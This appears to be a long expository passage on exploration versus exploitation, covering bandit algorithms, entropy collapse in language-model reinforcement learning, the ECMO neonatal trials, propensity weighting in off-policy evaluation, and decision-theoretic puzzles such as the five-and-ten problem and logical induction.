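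Thompson sampling does choose at random. It draws a plausible average reward for each option, given the data so far, and picks the option with the highest draw, as the textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* explains. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior on both success rates, then A fails once and B succeeds once. Thompson sampling would next pick A a sixth of the time. A greedy learner would never pick A at this point, and an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 would pick it 5% of the time. As evidence accumulates, Thompson sampling reduces the probability of picking the worse option toward zero without anyone setting a schedule.

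### Rewards chosen by an opponent

UCB1 relies on each option having a stable average reward. Suppose instead that an opponent sets the rewards for two options and knows the learner's rule. If the learner is deterministic, the opponent can work out its next choice and give that option a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. After T rounds the learner has earned nothing, while the better option would have earned at least T/2. If the learner chooses at random, the opponent can't know the draw in advance, even if they know the probabilities.

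Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed the algorithm Exp3 for this case. It keeps a weight w(i) for each option and chooses option i with probability

p(i) = (1−γ) w(i)/Σ w(j) + γ/K,

which is the mixture formula applied to actions. After each choice, Exp3 divides the reward by the probability of the chosen option and counts zero for the others. An option with a probability of 1% thus gets 100 times its reward in the 1% of rounds when it comes up, so the estimate is right on average. Exp3 then multiplies the chosen option's weight by e raised to γ/K times this estimate.

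The uniform part keeps the learner trying every option. Without it, the learner could stop choosing an option that gave low rewards at first and miss a later improvement. The minimum probability of γ/K also limits each estimate to K/γ, so a single lucky draw can't dominate the total.

If the learner knows the number of rounds T, it can set γ so that its expected regret against the best single option is at most 2.63 √(TK ln K), whatever rewards the opponent chooses. For two options and a million rounds, γ is about 0.0009 and the bound on expected regret is about 3,100. The table compares the methods on the example with success rates of 60% and 50%.

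| Method | Successes lost in 10,000 rounds | In 1,000,000 rounds | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 200 | 20,000 | Minimum expected loss |
| Constant ε = 0.1 | 50 | 5,000 | Long-run cost of random choices |
| ε = 1,000/t | 165 | 395 | Cost of random choices |
| UCB1 | 740 | 1,100 | Guaranteed maximum |
| Exp3, γ set for the run length | 310 | 3,100 | Guaranteed maximum, against any opponent |

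The learner can do without the uniform part even against an opponent. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) builds on a method called implicit exploration, which divides an option's loss by its probability plus a small constant. If an option with a probability of 0.001 produces a loss of 1, the plain estimate is 1,000. With a constant of 0.01, it is about 91. This understates the losses of rarely chosen options, which makes the learner more likely to try them, and it keeps the estimates from varying wildly.

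### When varied situations do the exploring

In many applications the learner sees some information, called the context, before it chooses, as when a news site has information about each reader. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) compared exploration methods on such problems. They used 525 datasets in which each example belongs to one of several classes, 5 in which it can belong to several at once, and 3 with graded costs. They treated the possible labels as actions and told the learner only whether the label it chose was right.

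Their main comparison used 330 datasets that they had not used to choose the methods' settings. For each pair of methods, they counted the datasets on which one was significantly better and subtracted the number on which it was significantly worse. RegCB, a confidence-bound method, came first. A purely greedy learner was a close second, with a net score of −7 against RegCB, +10 against Cover-NU (which chooses among several deliberately varied policies), +50 against a form of Thompson sampling and +54 against ε-greedy.

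The greedy method probably did well because the contexts varied enough to make it try different actions. A greedy news site shows sports stories to sports fans and recipes to cooks, so it keeps collecting data on both kinds of story without choosing at random. In the example with options A and B, every round was the same, so nothing could lead the learner back to A.

The greedy method's second place is less secure than it looks from these scores. When Bietti and colleagues recorded right and wrong choices as costs of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0, its score against RegCB fell to −64. When they tuned all settings separately for each dataset, it scored −93 against Cover-NU, although it had fewer settings to tune. It can also fail badly on problems that require deliberate exploration, and the simulations left out changes over time, which are a good reason to keep exploring. The greedy method's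 logs are of little use for estimating how other policies would have done.

The evidence against uniform exploration is more consistent. ε-greedy had a negative score against each of the other four methods under both ways of recording costs, with and without the extra tuning. Bietti and colleagues made Cover-NU by removing the uniform exploration from an older method, because that exploration could be very inefficient.

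### Language models that stop exploring

Developers now train language models to reason by letting them attempt problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, to each problem. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

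Softmax gives every possible answer a positive probability, but as with hypotheses, that is not enough. A behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each answer has a probability of 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%, of appearing in a group of 16. Training hardly ever reinforces it, however good it is, because it appears in only about one group in 625.

Training also tends to narrow the model's choices. The usual measure is entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens the model draws. Entropy is zero when the model always writes the same thing and 0.69 nats when it chooses evenly between two tokens. In entropy collapse, entropy falls quickly toward zero early in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model that was supposed to edit code but almost never succeeded. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, equivalent to going from an 85–15 choice between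 two tokens to a 99.5–0.5 choice. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall to updates that raise the scores of tokens that are already likely. They also fitted a formula to many training runs, in which performance R depends on entropy H:

R = −a eᴴ + b.

On this account, a model improves by using up its entropy, and its performance can't rise above b − a, the value at zero entropy.

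Later work suggests that this trade-off is not necessary. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) rewarded entropy only when it was below its level before training. Entropy dipped, recovered and stayed near that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, kept rising and ended higher than in an ordinary run. They also found that ordinary training made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. Rewarding entropy reduced this overconfidence, and penalizing it made the overconfidence worse.

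### Ways to keep entropy up

A fixed reward for entropy is the oldest remedy, but its weight is hard to choose. Jin and colleagues note that a small weight has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise sharply. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found better test results with a weight of 0.005 than with 0.001. *STARE* (2026) reports that drawing answers at a higher temperature only delays the collapse in entropy.

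Another approach is to loosen a limit in the training method. GRPO usually stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it is 20% above its value when the model wrote the answers. *DAPO* (2025) points out that this limits a token at 1% to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. The paper raises the upper limit to 28% but keeps the lower one at 20%, because loosening the lower limit would let training push unlikely tokens toward zero. If a token's probability starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises by the full limit in each round of sampling, it takes 26 rounds to reach 1% under the old limit and 19 under the new one. The token also has to appear in successful answers before its probability can start to rise this way.

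Looser clipping reliably raises entropy but improves accuracy only modestly. It raised DAPO's score on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. All of DAPO's changes together raised the score from 30% to 50%. The largest step, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing problems whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong.

The original form of GRPO also penalises the new model in proportion to its relative entropy from a reference model, usually the model before training. This prevents large changes overall but does little to protect rare behaviours. If the reference gives a behaviour probability r and the new model drops it, spreading that probability proportionally over everything else, the relative entropy is only −ln(1−r). For a behaviour at 1 in 10,000, that is 0.0001 nats. The relative entropy of the reference from the new model would be infinite. DAPO omits the penalty because a model that learns long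 reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov instead penalises change only on the tokens whose updates reduce entropy most, and their Clip-Cov blocks some of those updates.

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sets an explicit floor on entropy. Most tokens in a sentence are nearly certain, and forcing variety on them would ruin the text, so the method, ERA, applies the floor only to the 20% of tokens in each answer where the model was least certain. If their average entropy is below a threshold and the answer has a positive advantage, ERA doubles the scores before computing the update, as if the model were more confident than it is.

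Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and both lead to success equally often. An update for a successful answer raises the chosen token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. In an ordinary update, the average increase is the same for the common token (0.9 × 0.1) and the rare one (0.1 × 0.9). If the update is calculated with doubled scores, it uses probabilities of 98.8% and 1.2%, although the model still chooses the tokens 90% and 10% of the time. The common token's average increase is then 0.9 × 0.012, or 0.011, and the rare token's is 0.1 × 0.988, or 0.099, so the rare token becomes more likely.

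The table gives average scores on mathematics problems from three studies. Cui and colleagues' figures come from *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl. The last column comes from *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026). The studies used different models and tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Cui, 7 billion parameters | Cui, 32 billion | Kang, 7 billion | Yu, 7 billion |
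|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 31.7 |
| Looser upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | – | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 44.1 | 28.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 46.6 | 35.7 |
| ERA | – | – | 50.2 | – |

KL-Cov beats GRPO in every column. Clip-Cov beats it only in the study by Clip-Cov's inventors. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the larger Clip-Cov model's score on one test later fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, and the table gives its score from before that drop. ERA has the largest gain in its column, but that result also comes from the method's inventors.

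Yu and colleagues compared six training methods at two model sizes, with one run each, and found that higher entropy did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Entropy fell almost to zero early in training with a method called GTPO, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the problems in a standard set with one attempt per problem, close to GRPO's 71.8%. With 64 attempts per problem, GTPO's model solved 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO's and 94.8% for the untrained model. Low entropy matters more to a user who can check many attempts than to one who wants a single answer. Some of the entropy is also unhelpful, since wrong answers generally had more of it than right ones.

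As with ε, lowering the floor over time seems best. Kang and colleagues set ERA's threshold at 0.45 for 600 steps and then at 0.2 for another 500. *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports better results when entropy stays high early in training and then declines gradually.

An entropy floor still does not guarantee that any particular behaviour will be tried. An even choice between two tokens satisfies ERA's threshold of 0.45 even if every other token has a probability of almost zero. A behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. Choosing tokens uniformly at random would not help, because it would almost never produce a long, useful line of reasoning. To teach such a rare behaviour, developers have to make it more likely before this kind of training begins, for instance by showing the model worked examples.

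## Clinical trials and logged decisions: keeping every option possible

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a simplified heart–lung machine to keep a newborn alive while its lungs recover. The machine drains blood from a large vein, adds oxygen and pumps it back. By the early 1980s, a group led from the University of Michigan had tried it on 55 dying infants, of whom 56% survived. The doctors wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the infants. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes their compromise, a rule called randomised play-the-winner.

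The rule is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment (a ventilator and drugs). To choose each infant's treatment, the statisticians draw a ball and put it back. They add an ECMO ball whenever an infant survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, and a conventional ball after the opposite results. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, randomisation stops and every later infant gets that treatment.

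The first infant got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which gave the third a 3 in 4 chance of ECMO. That infant and the next seven all drew ECMO and survived. By the tenth infant, the chance of conventional treatment had fallen to 1 in 11. The doctors then gave ECMO to two more infants without randomising. In the end, all 11 infants on ECMO had survived and the only one on conventional treatment had died. (Survival here means leaving hospital. Three of the 11 died later.)

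Such a lopsided split had a substantial chance of occurring. After the first two results, if every infant on ECMO survives, the chance that infants three to ten all draw it is 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11, or 27%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs and the same first two results, the chance would have been about 8%. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) also attributes the trial's failure to the high variability of the play-the-winner rule.

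### What the Michigan trial could show

All 11 infants given ECMO survived, which is good evidence about its survival rate, since a true rate below 76% would produce that result less than one time in twenty. But one death is almost no evidence about conventional treatment. Even if 95% of infants survived on it, a single infant would have a one in twenty chance of dying.

Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the trial proved ECMO improves survival. For the missing comparison, they relied on their hospital's earlier records, in which more than 90% of infants this ill had died. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, lists reasons for doubt. The one infant on conventional treatment was the sickest in the trial, and another hospital had reported that 15 of 15 infants with the same main condition survived on a modified form of ventilation.

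Ware and colleagues then ran a trial at two Harvard hospitals, where 11 of 13 comparable infants (85%) had died on conventional treatment in 1982 and 1983. In the randomised part of the trial, 4 of 10 infants (40%) died on conventional treatment and none of 9 died on ECMO. With so few infants, the drop from 85% to 40% could be chance, but it shows how unreliable old records are as a substitute for a control group.

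A much larger British trial gave 185 infants from 55 hospitals an equal chance of referral for ECMO or conventional treatment between 1993 and 1995. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 30 of the 93 infants referred for ECMO died (32%), compared with 54 of the 92 who stayed on conventional treatment (59%). The risk of death with ECMO was 0.55 times the risk with conventional treatment, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.77. The organisers stopped the trial early because the advantage was clear. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) followed up the same children and found that the advantage persisted at age four.

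The Michigan doctors were right that ECMO saves lives, but their trial could not show how many. Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, pooled all four randomised trials in newborns and got a relative risk of death of 0.44. That figure comes almost entirely from the British trial.

The shortage of controls may also have delayed ECMO's wider use. Macrae and Field (2016) write in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of the two early American trials held it back. If the 92 British infants on conventional treatment had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 fewer would have died. Doctors also had doubts about ECMO's cost and long-term effects, so Michigan's design is not to blame for all of those deaths. But when few patients in one trial get the worse treatment, more patients in a later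 trial can end up being assigned to it.

Two recent reanalyses show how much the case for stopping in 1985 depends on prior beliefs. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) calculates an optimal design that would stop after a median of only two patients per treatment. If 80% really survived on ECMO and 20% on conventional treatment, 83% of trials using this design would end with ECMO declared better. But the design starts from a prior centred on 20% survival with conventional treatment, and in later trials 60% of conventionally treated patients survived at Harvard and 41% in Britain. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) gives some prior probability to ECMO having no effect, and finds that stopping was sensible only if that probability was low.

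### The positivity condition

Statisticians call the requirement that every option remain possible *positivity*, or overlap. The propensity of an option is the probability that the system chooses it in a given situation. Positivity holds if

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

for every option a in the comparison and every kind of person x it covers. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, make positive probabilities part of the definition of response-adaptive randomisation, the family of methods that includes the play-the-winner rule.

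The Michigan trial met this condition for its first ten infants, whose chance of conventional treatment was never below 1 in 11, but requiring only a nonzero chance was too weak, as it is with Cromwell's rule.

When a propensity is exactly zero, more data do not help. Suppose doctors never give a certain drug to patients over 80, who make up 20% of all patients, and that 60% of the others recover on it. If everyone took the drug, the overall recovery rate could be anything from 48% to 68%, depending on how many of the over-80s recovered. More records from the same doctors would not narrow that range. A statistician can estimate the missing recovery rate with a model, for instance by assuming that the trend among patients in their sixties and seventies continues. The conclusion then depends on an assumption that these data cannot test, just as Michigan's conclusion depended on the old hospital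 records.

### Weighting by propensity

When the propensities are positive and known, there is a simple way to estimate how well an option works. Count zero for each round in which the system chose something else, divide each outcome of the option by its propensity, and average over all n rounds:

estimate = (1/n) Σ 1(Aᵢ = a) Yᵢ / pᵢ.

Here Yᵢ is the outcome in round i, pᵢ is the propensity of option a, and 1(Aᵢ = a) is 1 if the system chose a and 0 otherwise. This is inverse-propensity weighting, which gives estimates that are right on average, as with Exp3 in the previous section.

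Rare options make the estimate noisy. For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate μ and a constant propensity p, a round contributes 1/p with probability pμ and zero otherwise. The average of the square is pμ × 1/p² = μ/p, so the variance per round is

μ/p − μ².

At a success rate of 50%, this is 0.75 for an option chosen half the time and 49.75 for one chosen 1% of the time. The rarer option therefore needs about 66 times as many rounds for the same precision. The table gives the number of rounds needed for a standard error of five percentage points, both with weighting and with a plain average of the option's outcomes.

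| Propensity | Rounds with weighting | Rounds with a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 200 |
| 20% | 900 | 500 |
| 10% | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 19,900 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 199,900 | 100,000 |
| 0 | impossible | impossible |

The plain average needs fewer rounds because it doesn't depend on how often the option came up. But it can be badly wrong if the propensities change along with the patients. Suppose a trial treats 100 patients in its first month and 100 in its second. The patients in the second month are healthier, so 80% recover instead of 40%, whichever treatment they get. An adaptive rule gives the new treatment to 50% of patients in the first month and 90% in the second. The plain averages are then 66% for the new treatment (92 of 140) and 47% for the old one (28 of 60), a difference of 19 points that comes entirely from timing. Weighting by propensity gives 60% for both.

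A "doubly robust" estimate starts from a model's prediction for each person and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct the model's errors. In the example with a propensity of 1%, even the crude prediction that everyone has a 50% chance reduces the variance per round from 49.75 to 25. If the propensities are known, the estimate is right on average even when the model is wrong. If a propensity is zero, the model's prediction is never corrected.

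Designers of an adaptive experiment can control its precision by keeping propensities within fixed limits. Suppose a health app learns when to send its users reminders to exercise, and its designers keep the probability of a reminder between 20% and 80%. In the table's example, estimating the effect of either choice then takes at most three times as many decisions as under an even split. But the app still sends a reminder in at least a fifth of the cases where its algorithm predicts that one would be useless.

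### Logs from recommender systems

A streaming service that has designed a new recommender would like to know how well it works before any user sees it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from a log of what the current system recommended. Each outcome R gets a weight equal to the new system's probability of making that recommendation, divided by the current system's:

estimate = (1/N) Σ R × new probability / logged probability.

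The log must therefore contain randomised choices and their propensities, the probabilities with which the system made them. If a system always shows its top item, its log can only be used to evaluate new systems that make the same choice.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that how a service randomises can greatly change how much data it needs to evaluate a new system. In one simulation, the new system recommended the ten best of 10,000 items with equal probability. One log came from choosing uniformly among all 10,000 items, and another from choosing uniformly among the ten that looked best according to noisy estimates. Evaluation was as accurate with 1,000 observations from the second log as with 100,000 from the first.

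The uniformly random log was less accurate because, on average, only one of its 1,000 recommendations is among the ten items that matter. That observation has a weight of 0.1/0.0001, or 1,000, so a single success moves the estimate from 0 to 1. (The Chatterjee–Diaconis formula also gives a threshold of 1,000 draws here.) The more accurate log violated positivity for 9,990 items, some of which may have belonged to the true top ten, but the small bias from missing items caused much less error here than a floor spread evenly over thousands of irrelevant ones.

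Douglas and colleagues call this the reward–coverage tradeoff. Concentrating on items with high expected reward reduces the variance, but the log also has to cover whatever the new system might recommend. If the designer knows nothing about the rewards or the future system, uniform randomisation has the smallest worst-case error. If the designer knows both, the best probability for each item is proportional to

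new system's probability × √(success rate).

Suppose the new system shows two items equally often, with success rates of 64% and 4%. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.2, so the logging system should show the first item 80% of the time. This reduces the variance of the estimate by 40% compared with running the new system itself, and raises the success rate during logging from 34% to 52%.

The designer needs the log because the success rates are unknown. Douglas and colleagues prove that using noisy estimates instead of the true rates increases the variance, and they recommend first pulling the estimates towards their average. If the log will be used to evaluate several candidate systems, it should cover all of them. Where the ideal probabilities are impractical, Douglas and colleagues suggest favouring the items that currently look best without always choosing the top one. In their simulations,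 well-tuned versions of this approach come close to the optimum.

### The tradeoff between regret and error

A learner that wants high rewards should soon stop choosing bad options, but one that wants to measure how bad they are should keep trying them. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, characterise the experiments for which neither regret nor estimation error can improve without the other getting worse. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their bound says that, on the hardest problems,

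error × √regret

cannot fall below a fixed level, where the error is in the estimated difference between options.

A rough calculation shows where this comes from. If an option's success rate is Δ below the best option's and the learner tries it m times, the regret is mΔ and the error in its estimated success rate is about 1/√m. The error times the square root of the regret is then about √Δ, regardless of m. Halving the error requires four times as many tries and so four times the regret.

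One can choose a point on this frontier by setting how fast the floor shrinks. In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) have the learner choose uniformly at random in round t with probability 1/(2tᵅ), where α is between 0 and ½. The table applies this to the earlier example of two options with success rates of 60% and 50%, over a million rounds, assuming that the learner picks the better option whenever it doesn't choose at random.

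| α | Tries of the worse option | Successes lost | Standard error of the difference | Error × √regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 0.11 points | 0.18 |
| ¼ | 10,500 | 1,050 | 0.49 points | 0.16 |
| ½ | 500 | 50 | 2.2 points | 0.16 |

An experiment with constant propensities estimates the difference between two options with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, the fastest possible rate, but its regret grows in proportion to n. A method with logarithmic regret tries the worse option only about ln n times, so its error shrinks like 1/√(ln n). It can therefore find the better option without ever getting a precise estimate of how much better it is. Halving the error it has after a million rounds means multiplying ln n by four, which takes 10²⁴ rounds.

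Later papers find the same tension in more complicated experiments. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, extend the frontier to cases where one person's treatment affects other people, as with vaccines. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference*, also drop the assumption of stable average rewards. They find that an error of order 1/√T after T rounds still requires regret proportional to T. Their method produces confidence intervals designed to stay valid whenever the experimenter stops. *Beyond ATE* (2025) studies treatment effects that vary with a person's characteristics.

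Xie and colleagues consider choices that combine several components, such as a set of changes to a video platform. If the learner receives a separate result for each component instead of only the total, the error falls while the regret stays of the same order. Measuring each component separately can therefore partly substitute for a higher floor.

In *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) show that adaptive experiments can be worthwhile for estimation alone if some options have noisier outcomes than others, because the noisier ones need more observations. With success rates of 50% and 2%, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14. The split that minimizes total squared error gives the first option 78% of the rounds, and the error is 24% lower than with an even split. The experimenter has to learn the standard deviations along the way, but they show that adaptive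 designs can still have lower error than an even split, even at modest sample sizes. If the outcomes are equally noisy, an even split is best.

They then combine estimation error and regret in a single objective, and give three methods whose combined loss shrinks like N^(−1/3) over N rounds. That is the same rate as the best fixed allocation could achieve with full knowledge of the options. A simplified version of the problem shows how a floor should depend on the length of an experiment. Suppose the loss is the standard error of the worse option's success rate plus the average reward lost per round. If the worse option gets a share p of the rounds, its success rate is 50% and the gap is 0.1, the loss is

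0.5/√(pN) + 0.1p.

The best share p is 18% for 1,000 rounds and 1.8% for a million. These figures depend on how much one values precision relative to reward, but the best p always falls tenfold when the experiment gets a thousand times longer. Two of the three methods mix an ordinary reward-seeking algorithm with some choices made for estimation, so they are simple to add to an existing system, which matters to companies that run many experiments. Lin and colleagues mention a Netflix test of prepaid cards that adaptively assigned about 125,000 visitors over two months.

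### Assigning a treatment believed to be worse

In a trial like Michigan's, a probability floor can lead to a child's death, whereas on a streaming service it wastes some users' time on mediocre recommendations. In a comment published with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the earlier evidence for ECMO was already so strong that randomising infants in the Harvard trial was unethical. Both trials also sought consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO, so the other parents did not learn that chance had decided their child's treatment.

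One defence of randomisation is clinical equipoise, a term from the ethicist Benjamin Freedman. It allows a trial while experts as a group disagree about which treatment is better, even if the doctors involved have a preference. Equipoise plausibly held for ECMO in the 1980s, when supporters called it a breakthrough and sceptics worried about brain haemorrhages. But it can disappear during a trial as results accumulate.

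The Harvard trial of ECMO used a stopping rule. It began with equal randomisation and planned to end it at the fourth death in either group, after which every infant would get the other treatment. In effect, this set a high probability floor for a short time. Ten infants received conventional treatment before the switch, enough for a rough comparison. In the Michigan trial, where the probability of conventional treatment fell gradually, only one infant received it. Ware calculated that at the switch, even with a prior that favoured neither treatment, ECMO had an 89% probability of being better and only a 1% probability of being worse. He found further randomisation hard to defend at that point. The next 20 infants all got ECMO, and 19 survived.

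Ware also points out an ethical problem with low floors. A trial that changes the odds gradually can run for a long time while still assigning the occasional patient to a treatment that everyone expects to be worse. Some statisticians conclude that a trial should keep its probabilities constant while randomising is acceptable, then stop randomising. This argument is strong when patients may die within days. Shrinking floors are easier to justify when each bad choice does little harm, as with app reminders, or when the question will stay open for years.

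Specialists still disagree about adaptive randomisation in medicine. Robertson and colleagues quote one statistician's advice to "Just Say No" and another group's view that it is often better than equal randomisation, both statistically and ethically. They also point out that a trial's result affects future patients. A trial with adaptive probabilities can benefit patients overall, even if it needs more participants to reach a firm conclusion.

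Another way to lower the floor is to accept some bias in the estimate. Suppose 10% of people have a 1% chance of getting a treatment, the rest have a 50% chance, and half of each group would recover if treated. The largest inverse-propensity weight is then 100. Capping the weights at 20 lowers the average estimate of the recovery rate from 50% to 46%, but makes the estimate much less variable. After 1,000 people, the typical error is 5.0 points with the cap and 7.5 without it. After 10,000 people, it is 4.1 points with the cap and 2.4 without it, because more data reduce the noise but not the bias. A cap therefore suits small trials and should rise as the data accumulate.

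Enough variety among participants might remove much of the conflict. Zhang and Wang cite a 2024 result by Duan and colleagues, who found that regret and estimation error may both reach their best rates if participants differ enough. A purely greedy learner can do well for the same reason, as in the news-site example of the previous section. But if older patients never get a drug, its effect on them still has to be estimated with a model. If ECMO had been better for some newborns and conventional treatment for others, Michigan's doctors could have learned about both without giving any infant the treatment they believed was worse. They expected ECMO to be better for every infant in the trial, so only randomisation could have given them a control group.

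## Agents that reason about their own choices: exploration and counterfactuals

A doctor who never prescribes a certain drug can still ask what would happen if they did. For a computer agent that can predict its own behaviour, even asking that question is a problem. Suppose the agent compares its options by conditional probability. The probability of result B if it takes action A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A).

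If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain it will not take A, both numbers on the right are zero. The formula then gives 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, so the agent has no estimate of what A would lead to. To choose well, it needs counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if it took an action it will not take.

### Five dollars or ten

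Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of its environment, which pays out whichever bill it takes. Before acting, the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, an agent that searches for long enough always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

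Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". Suppose S has a proof. Then the agent finds the proof and takes $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S, so the proof exists and the agent takes the $5.

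The reasoning is circular but valid, and more thinking does not help. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would earn it nothing, and the proof works only because the agent rejects the $10.

A little uncertainty about the agent's own behaviour often doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do other harmful things too. The probability of harm given that it goes right is now defined, but it makes the right-hand path look disastrous even if the path is safe. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake that further experience of the left-hand path can't correct.

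### The chicken rule

For agents that rely on proofs, there is a neat repair. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent begins by "playing chicken with the universe": if there is a proof that it does not take some action, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it looks for a proof of what each action pays and picks the best one. (The halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether such proofs exist, which no real computer can always do.)

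The chicken rule blocks the circular proof if the proof system proves only true statements. Taking the $10 provably pays $10, because that is how the environment works. If there were also a proof that taking it pays $0, the two together would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the agent compares $5 with $10 and takes the $10 without triggering the rule.

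*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent with the same protection built in. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first option that provably leads to one of them. If it could prove that it would not take some option, that option would provably lead to anything, including the best outcome, so the agent might take it after all. But the protection works only when an agent evaluates its own choices. If the same method evaluates a program that always outputs "Low", it may recommend "Medium" even when "High" would be better. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so "Medium" provably leads to the best outcome.

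### Rare actions and unreliable estimates

Agents that learn from experience can use ε-exploration instead. Besides providing data, it keeps P(A) away from zero. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory rounds as a special case and not apply what it learns in them to ordinary rounds. One solution is for the agent to take an action whenever it becomes too sure that it won't.

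P(A) should also not be too small. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) studies probabilities for questions that a calculation could settle but that the learner has no time to work out. For example, someone without time to factor 7,614,829 might put the chance that it is prime at a little over 20%, based on the general frequency of primes and the fact that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. The number is not prime, since it equals 271 × 28,099. An optimal estimator is an efficient algorithm whose average squared error no other efficient algorithm can beat by more than a negligible amount.

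Kosoy proves that dividing an optimal estimate of P(A and B) by one of P(A) gives an estimate of the conditional probability P(B | A), but that the allowance for error grows by a factor of 1/P(A). For example, suppose action A succeeds half the time it is taken, and the estimate of P(A and success) is too high by 0.002. If the agent takes the action 50% of the time, the estimated success rate is 0.252/0.5, or 50.4%. If it takes the action 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.007/0.01, or 70%. A minimum probability of 1% on every action limits the factor to 100, compared with a million for a minimum of one in a million.

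### Markets in mathematical sentences

An agent that reasons about its own program needs probabilities for many mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns them. It treats each statement's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. One program slowly proves theorems while simulated traders buy and sell shares.

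The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader with a limited amount at risk can make unlimited profits from them. "Efficient" means that the trader's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The condition rules out Dutch books that a trader could repeat without end, so if exactly one of three sentences must be true, their prices eventually add up to about $1. If no efficient method predicts very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

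Logical inductors can break Cromwell's rule on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price to zero on day 23, because traders can earn only a finite amount from those days. A false zero is also not permanent, because the market's price tomorrow is not a multiple of today's price, as it is in Bayesian updating.

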